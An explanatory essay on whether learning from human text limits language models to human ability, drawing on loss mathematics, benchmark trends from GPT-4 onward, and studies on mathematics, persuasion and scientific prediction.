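# Whether training on human data limits language models to human ability, and whether search can lift the limit

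## What is the human-data ceiling, and who believes in it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, and people wrote nearly all of the text it first trains on. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many have concluded that models like it must level off near the ability of a smart human because they learn from what people wrote. This supposed limit is called the human-data ceiling.

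People who accept this conclusion usually also suggest how a machine could get past the limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became far stronger than any human at chess and Go by searching ahead for better moves than it would have chosen without search, then training on what the search found. If a language model could do something similar with proofs or computer programs, they argue, it would no longer be learning from people, and the limit would no longer apply.

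Whether human data imposes a ceiling and whether search helps are separate questions. Someone can believe in the ceiling and still doubt that AlphaZero's method would lift it, because a board game has rules that settle who won, and most questions people ask a language model have no such rules. Someone can also think that there is no ceiling and that search helps anyway.

### How a language model learns

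Software first cuts the text into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. The model itself is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

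L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8, about 0.22, at that position, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

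This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Any later training is called post-training. In it, developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate, collect human ratings of its replies, and let it practise on tasks. For years pretraining used far more computing power than post-training, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that post-training has begun to match and overtake it over the last year. An argument about what a model can gain from predicting human text therefore applies fully to a base model but only partly to a current commercial model.

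To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, a process called sampling. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these stay the same at T = 1 but become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, the likelier token has a probability of 0.98. When T is near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time.

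In reinforcement learning, the system has no text to copy. It tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The policy is the part of the system that assigns probabilities to the next action. In a language model the next action is the next token, so the model itself is the policy. A value model estimates how well an unfinished game or proof will turn out, which lets a search abandon a bad line early. A verifier checks whether the finished answer is right, and it may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, an answer key or another model. For AlphaZero, the rules of the game served as the verifier. Much of the dispute over language models is about what could serve as theirs.

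### Three limits under one name

People who speak of the ceiling may have any of three limits in mind, and they often slide between them.

The training objective might be the obstacle, because it doesn't reward a model for doing better than the humans whose text it predicts. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often human authors continue a text in each way. If 70 percent of authors give the same wrong answer to a question and 30 percent give the right one, a model that reproduces this split has an average loss of 0.61. A model that puts 99 percent on the right answer has an average loss of 3.23, and further training would push it back towards the common mistake. This example assumes that nothing earlier in the text indicates what kind of author wrote it. If something does, a model gets the lowest loss by distinguishing the kinds of author and imitating each,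 which is harder than being any one of them. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this kind of objection to the ceiling argument.

One way to test this limit is to give people and language models the same word-prediction task and see whether the models stop improving once they match human accuracy. They don't seem to. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) addresses a problem for scientists who want to use language models as stand-ins for human readers and find that the models predict words too well, because they have superhuman memory for both their training data and the passage at hand. The proposed remedies include training on less text and using temperature to make the predictions less certain. Beating people at word prediction doesn't show superhuman reasoning, though, since better memory could account for much of the lead.

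The obstacle might instead be the data. Even the best learner cannot get from a library what is neither written there nor implied by what is written. An unproved theorem may follow from published ones, so a strong enough reasoner could in principle reach it without new information, but the outcome of a drug trial that nobody has run mostly does not follow from anything in print. If the data is the real obstacle, we should expect it to limit models much more in medicine than in mathematics.

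Researchers can study the data limit on a small scale by controlling exactly what each source knows. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts, each with a different area of expertise, to generate training data from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). They found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model outperform its sources, an outcome known as transcendence. A model that learns from many authors is therefore not limited to what any one of them knows. The experiment can't settle whether the sum of human writing is a limit, because its simulated world has a fixed stock of facts.

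The data limit is different from the "data wall", the prospect that developers will run out of fresh text to train on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that this will happen later in the decade. The data limit would hold even if people wrote a hundred times as much, so long as they wrote the same sort of thing.

The remaining possibility is that the trained model could do more but writes like a typical author by default, because typical authors wrote most of its training data. Researchers can test for this by varying the prompt, the temperature or the number of attempts without changing the parameters. If performance improved greatly without the model receiving new information, that would mean it already had the ability but didn't show it under ordinary sampling.

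Language models don't reproduce every human weakness. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compares models with 50 human participants on a set of memory tasks. The models scored close to the maximum on all of them, and didn't perform like people even when the prompt told them to behave like humans with limited memory. The paper reports a closer fit only after the researchers had the model compress the material into four chunks and answer from those alone. But a model's recall of its prompt comes from how the network processes input, and may have little to do with the habits of the average author. Those habits could have much more influence on how a model approaches a hard problem.

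AlphaZero trains to win rather than to imitate, produces games that no human ever played, and has no typical author to default to. Because its method changes all three things at once, its success in Go is poor evidence about which of the limits, if any, constrains language models.

### The believers

In everyday discussion, the prediction tends to be modest. A system that predicts what a human would say will come to know more than any human, but its reasoning will end up not far above ours and its creativity perhaps below. On this view, real insight requires rebuilding concepts from simpler parts, and the model handles only finished concepts. People often support this with a thought experiment. If we discovered intelligent aliens, a language model could hardly guess their next word unless they happened to think as we do. Likewise, it could never guess a superintelligence's next word, only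 what a person imagines a superintelligence would say. But a human who had never met the aliens couldn't guess their next word either, and we couldn't infer from that how well the human reasons.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the case at more length and with more authority in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver played a central part in AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Imitating humans, they write, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". This claim is about imitation in isolation, and it is qualified by "likely" and by "many" topics rather than all. Their reasons mostly concern the data limit. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, the sources good enough to improve a strong model, and that existing human data cannot contain new theorems or technologies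 because these lie outside what humans understand.

Silver and Sutton point out that an agent that learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each explanation to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton write that an agent without such contact with the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

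The phrase "impenetrable ceiling" also comes from their essay, where it refers specifically to a limit in reinforcement learning. When a human expert judges an answer without waiting to see its consequences, the system usually cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. This ceiling comes from the human judgment used in post-training. They propose using rewards from the environment instead, such as a learner's exam results or a measurement of carbon dioxide. They also see progress in language models that run their own code and learn from what happens, and they cite AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as an example. It started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

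By 2026, Silver's position had hardened. When he left DeepMind to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, Fortune (2026) described him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who regarded it as the only way to an AI that could surpass human knowledge. In an April interview, WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he called human data "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided "an amazing shortcut", and likened systems that learn for themselves to a renewable supply. He expects most AI companies to fail in their plan to reach superintelligence through the coding and research skills of language models. His analogy is more favorable to human data than his forecast, because fossil fuel powered the industry that later built renewable energy sources.

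Investors have backed him heavily. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round to date. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This is much more ambitious than the second half of the claim requires. AlphaProof started from human proofs, while Ineffable's learner would have to rediscover language and mathematics before it could improve on them. One can doubt that it will and still think that search could take an existing language model beyond the abilities of the people it learned from.

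Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and both founders call synthetic data (training material that a machine produces) "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update what it has learned. "All learning is continual," Sutton says. Their objection is to models that stop learning when training ends, so it would apply even if humans had written none of the training data. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope of lifting the ceiling by having a model search, training it on the results and then freezing it again.

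Other well-known doubters have different concerns, so they should not all be counted as believers in a human-data ceiling. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling up language models will not get them even to human level, which is a different prediction from levelling off there. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left, sees continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports.

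### Those who expect models to go further

The same article notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the newsletter Transformer's 2026 survey of the dispute, finds little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working soon, and traces much of the scepticism to a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't produce superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes much further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind after watching progress in fields where answers can be checked,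 and he expects AI to speed up AI research. His view is hard to set against Silver's, because this kind of progress relies on verifiers, as Silver's approach does.

It is less clear where DeepMind's own researchers stand. Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay that the DeepMind Institute published in November, discusses several routes from AGI (a system with roughly human abilities across the board) to superintelligence, including simply more scale. But according to the Russian-language summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he concedes that scaling is running into a shortage of good data, and that researchers disagree on whether present designs can learn to form fundamentally new concepts. He thinks greater speed and numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, but he does not treat scale as a guarantee.

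In their longer report, Genewein and colleagues come closest to the idea of a ceiling when they describe what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mainly from concepts that humans have already formed, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw data, and single systems may level off near human ability as a result. Even then, Genewein and colleagues argue, a great many fast copies working together could far outdo people, much as a research institute outdoes any one of its members. They are less worried about the data wall. Training a model naively on its own output can make it worse, but a model that spends extra computation improving its answers, and then trains on the improved ones, might bootstrap itself somewhat as AlphaZero did. They conclude that a shortage of data could turn out to slow progress without fundamentally blocking it.

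This has the best prospects in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes having an AI write many problems, keeping the ones whose answers check out, and training the next model on those. The optimists in that article expect the gains to spread to most other work, with only a little human data needed to confirm them. Their critics expect the spread to take considerably longer.

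## Did language models level off near human ability after GPT-4?

Progress at the frontier slowed after GPT-4. For about fifteen months from March 2023, no laboratory released a model much better than OpenAI's. The best models then began to improve much faster. The slow period supports the idea that human data limits models to human ability only if that limit caused the slowdown and the models stalled near human ability.

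### A common scale

Individual tests are a poor way to measure progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. Later models have little room to improve on a test where GPT-4 scores near the maximum, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the 2026 models. To compare models across the whole period, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

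The method resembles the way exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. It treats the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test as unknown numbers, then looks for the values that best fit all the results. For a companion index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, and two more units raise it to 88 percent.

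Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. No point on the scale marks human ability, so the index can date a slowdown but can't tell us how close to human ability it happened. These scores of record-setting models come from an edition by Epoch AI with data to 1 September 2026:

| Release | Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
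| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI has since scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. In an earlier edition, it scored GPT-4 at 125.8. Scores shift a little between editions because Epoch recalculates them as results come in.

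### The slow fifteen months

If we use that earlier figure, the frontier rose by 4.2 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a little over three points a year. Most of that gain came at the end. Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake GPT-4, came out almost a year after it and scored less than one point higher. o1 came out six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 12.7 points higher. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose by about 14 points a year.

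The slow period is less certain than it looks from these figures, because GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, while o1's is under three. If GPT-4's true score was near 121, the frontier was rising by about seven points a year and the slowdown was much smaller, but if the score was near 130, there was no progress.

GPT-4 was also unusually good for its date. Epoch fits a straight line to the scores of the best non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out long working, and the line rises six points a year. GPT-4 scored about three points above the line, which put it roughly half a year ahead of the trend. Claude 3 Opus scored nearly three points below it, and by September 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was back on the line. Even if the field had improved steadily, it would have seemed to stall for a while after a model that far ahead of the trend.

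Comparing models with people requires a different scale. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the METR results that Epoch reproduces, GPT-4 managed tasks that take a person 5.4 minutes, and GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months later, managed 6.6 minutes. This scale also shows a plateau, but one well below the level of skilled people, who routinely finish tasks that take them all day. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 289 minutes, although the interval around that estimate runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours.

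Someone who believes in the ceiling could argue that METR's tasks reward persistence and skill with tools, which written text barely records, and that GPT-4 had already reached the level of a bright graduate on questions that can be answered immediately. That is a fair argument, but it reduces the claim to a ceiling on quick answers, which is much less interesting than a ceiling on intelligence and gives no reason to expect a limit for a model that can take its time.

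### Why progress slowed

Models that mostly imitate people kept improving after GPT-4, which they should not have done if human data had caused the stall. GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch counts as non-reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025, about 11 points above GPT-4. The comparison stops there because Epoch treats every later model as a reasoning model. Laboratories also do not publish their full training recipes, and a model that answers without visible reasoning may still have learned from the output of one that reasons. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore credit GPT-4.5's gains to human text alone.

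A simpler explanation is that almost nobody trained a much bigger model. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, with a wide margin of error. Its estimates for the leading models of the next fifteen months are all less than twice that: 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus, 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o and 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

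Most of these estimates are partly circular. Epoch inferred the figures for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from benchmark scores, so a model that scores like GPT-4 will seem to have used about as much computing power as GPT-4. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more independent because it is based on a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

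Computing power can't be the full explanation, though. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about a sixth as much as GPT-4 and scored seven points higher. Epoch AI calculates that better software cuts the training compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a training run of GPT-4's size a year later should have produced a noticeably better model.

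Most companies weren't in a position to do that, because they started so far behind. In July 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 113.6. A year later Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 129.0, a gain of more than 15 points while the frontier rose by less than four. OpenAI was already at the frontier and seems to have put much of its effort into lowering cost. Its small, cheap GPT-4o mini slightly outscored the original GPT-4 in July 2024. A ceiling would also make companies converge on one level, so the pattern doesn't settle the matter. But the followers kept improving after they caught up, which counts against a ceiling.

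The tests may have made progress look flatter than it was. People wrote the questions and the answer keys, so a perfect score shows only that a model agrees with the key, and a model that gives a better answer is marked wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes models had largely saturated the benchmarks by the time GPT-4 arrived. Saturation would help explain why GPT-4's interval is so wide. It fits less well with the second half of 2024, when scores on an index of similar tests rose by more than 12 points.

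A shortage of text is the least convincing explanation. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, trained on 18 trillion and 14.8 trillion tokens. The best text is a small part of the stock and could run short sooner, but developers in 2023 still had plenty of text left to collect.

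The most likely explanation for the slow period is therefore that one company got ahead early, the others spent a year catching up, and nobody released a much larger model in the meantime. A limit from training on human data could have contributed, but the record up to mid-2024 can be explained without it.

### What happened to pretraining

In late 2024 The Information, and then several newspapers, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all got disappointing results from bigger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, a larger model than its predecessors, seemed to confirm this a few months later, although it beat GPT-4o by almost nine points, more than the frontier had gained in the whole slow period. But o1, which was already two months old and had improved through a different kind of training, scored five points higher still. Companies therefore had good reason to spend their next dollar on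 that kind of training, whether or not pretraining had hit a limit.

OpenAI published more direct evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code that they had not trained on. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, GPT-4 about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent.

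Most of the later improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's internal model. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take six months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes how little the loss differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

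The loss was nearly flat through 2024 and 2025 and then fell seven times faster, which is hard to explain if pretraining was improving steadily, or if it had stalled because models had learned all they could from human text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as support for his title, and he seems to be right about the recent models. OpenAI attributes the 2026 speed-up mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But without knowing what the newer models trained on, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from human text and how much from text that other models wrote.

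The flat part of the line may be partly an artefact of a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, this would hide real progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes that the held-out sample is small. The sample also contains only code, and no other laboratory has published comparable figures.

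Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of a model's ability. Pachocki's own caveats, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), include the fact that chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing) makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. And while the loss fell seven times faster, the frontier score on the index rose only slightly faster than usual, by about 16 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, against a longer-run rate of 14. If lower loss were the main source of ability, the score should have sped up much more, unless the index measures gains near the top poorly.

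### What the timing of o1 can show

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They were trained with reinforcement learning and write out long chains of working before they answer. The faster rise in the index roughly coincides with their arrival. Epoch finds that separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predict later scores best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

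One of Epoch's own analyses seems to date the speed-up too early for reasoning models to explain it. Its best estimate for a single date when the frontier sped up was April 2024, with a 90 percent interval ending on 19 August, three weeks before o1-preview came out. But that analysis required the lines before and after the change to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. If we extend Epoch's two separate lines backwards, they cross in about February 2024, even though the reasoning models only began in September. A jump in September would therefore move the estimated date back into the spring.

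However, o1 does not account for all of the speed-up. Other improvements came before reasoning models, or at least alongside them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, handled tasks of 19 minutes on METR's scale, almost three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo had managed in April. Non-reasoning models gained a further 7.6 points between that June and GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year.

The slow period ended without a sudden new supply of human text, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models as such had reached their limit. Epoch lists three changes that came within a few months of one another: more reinforcement learning in post-training, more computing power spent on each answer, and visible chains of reasoning. The timing can't show which of these mattered, or whether the added training gave models new abilities or brought out abilities they already had from pretraining.

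A ceiling on imitation could explain these months: imitation was running out, and progress resumed when reinforcement learning took over, much as Silver and Sutton would expect. The pattern of the speed-up gives this explanation some support. Epoch found it in the general index, in METR's task lengths and in mathematics, all of which rely heavily on programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not concentrated on. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison, so it could have missed a real change. For most work outside programming and mathematics, there is no comparable record of whether progress sped up.

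### Where systems now exceed experts

Mathematics has the clearest results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4. By the summer, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent for the model of the same name.

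Few mathematicians, if any, could match that score across so many specialities. But someone already knew the answer to each problem, so a model could reach 100 percent by being as good as each problem's author in that author's own field. That would take expert ability across an extraordinary range of fields, but it wouldn't require going beyond what people know.

Open problems are a better test, because no one knows the answers yet. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, some famous and some that few people have seriously tried, and The Decoder reports that an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos have each solved a longstanding one. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and that after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get answers to long-standing questions one after another. This is OpenAI's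 account of its own model, but it is the strongest evidence against the simplest version of the ceiling, in which a language model can only return what people already know.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The number of new theorems that survive review may therefore be lower than 722.

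It is also unclear how original the mathematics is. A model that settles a question with known tools has found a new result without inventing a concept, so it hasn't crossed the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe, which concerns concepts. One OpenAI paper may build new theory, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports a dispute over which earlier work it should have cited. If that work already contains the main ideas, the paper is a weaker example of invention than it first appeared.

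OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Human specialists had missed them all. This could largely be because a model can read far more code than a person, so the result doesn't show that any single flaw was beyond human understanding.

Models have also surpassed experts at persuasion, which doesn't suit automatic checking in the way mathematics and security do. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This should not have happened if learning from human persuaders limited a model to their level. The study offers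 little evidence about how the models surpassed the experts, because commercial systems also learn from human ratings of their replies, which may reward persuasive writing.

### Where they fall short

Open-ended research is harder for them than these results suggest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These are only two case studies, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. But the results fit the rest of the evidence, since experiments that run can still fail to answer the question in a way that experts accept, and no automatic test catches that.

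Language models also do poorly at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of small interactive worlds, which people can usually do easily. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record, and matched or beat human performance in four worlds that no model had solved before. Anthropic has not explained the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and that purpose-made data or reinforcement learning on similar puzzles could account for the gain.

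Guanghan Ning's private test, Witness, gives some support to that suspicion. Ning found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. If general reasoning had improved as much as the ARC-AGI-3 score implied, Opus 5 should have done better than Opus 4.8 on that second puzzle.

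GPT-6 Astra has since scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3, but its score depends on the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7 percent with its standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that includes OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context. OpenAI quotes the higher score. The lower score is the fairer comparison with people, because they need no special setup to play these games.

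Models haven't mastered ordinary computer work either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 74.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions by specialists in many fields. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that this figure is Anthropic's own. A specialist would probably outscore the model on questions from their own field but do much worse than it on the whole exam.

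A stronger model isn't always more useful. Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is only one user's impression, but it concerns one of the newest models in OpenAI's record of falling loss.

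## Does learning to predict human text limit a model to human ability?

The mathematical case for a limit is short. Let Q be the true distribution of human text and P the distribution that a model has learned. The model's expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when P equals Q. At that point the model writes exactly as humans do, and training has nothing left to improve. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reject the conclusion that a model pretrained on human data can't surpass human intelligence, though they accept that someone could reasonably draw it from this.

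The equation is correct, but it doesn't show how hard it is to work out the right probabilities. A person can easily write a text that nobody else could continue correctly from the halfway point.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose each line of a list on the internet gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and put the answer first. A model predicting the line from left to right is given 8633 and has to work out the primes.

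The product determines both factors, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero on them. If we treat each number as one token, a model that could only guess among the 21 two-digit primes would have a loss of ln 21, or about 3.04, on the first factor. It could lower its loss by learning to factor. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, the author would still only have to multiply them. No known method lets an ordinary computer recover factors that large in a practical amount of time, so the objective would reward an ability that nobody has.

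Less artificial texts can also be harder to predict than to write. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that reveals the criminal near the end. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues, but a model can only predict the name reliably by working it out from those clues. Yudkowsky adds that people often spend hours or days on a passage, while a model has a fixed amount of computation for each token.

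A small experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that models can learn methods their source never used. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table that gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The model saw the sequence but only part of the table, so it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen, while the program had looked them up. The model learned to do this, and its loss fell to the theoretical minimum. In a harder version, the model had to recover hidden inputs to a scrambling rule, and the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

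### Text that records more than its authors knew

Cleo Nardo argues in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* that although people type the text on the internet, what they type depends on the world around them. Nardo's example is a collection of chess games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Even if a person typed in every move, a model could minimise its loss on those games only by learning to play at Stockfish's level.

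Someone who thinks human data limits models to human ability can fairly object that Stockfish's games aren't human data in the relevant sense, because a superhuman player produced the moves. The results sections of scientific papers are a better example. Humans wrote them, but they had to run the experiments to find out what to write.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell a study's real outcome from an altered one. The researchers took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a different outcome. They counted the version whose text a model predicted better as its choice, so the test drew directly on next-token prediction. On average, the models chose correctly 81.4 percent of the time, and 171 neuroscientists did so 63.4 percent of the time.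 Counting only the answers of people with the most expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2 percent.

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which suggests they were using the background and methods to judge the result. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Base models did better than the versions trained for conversation. These results are strong evidence that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, although choosing between two finished results is much easier than predicting one from scratch.

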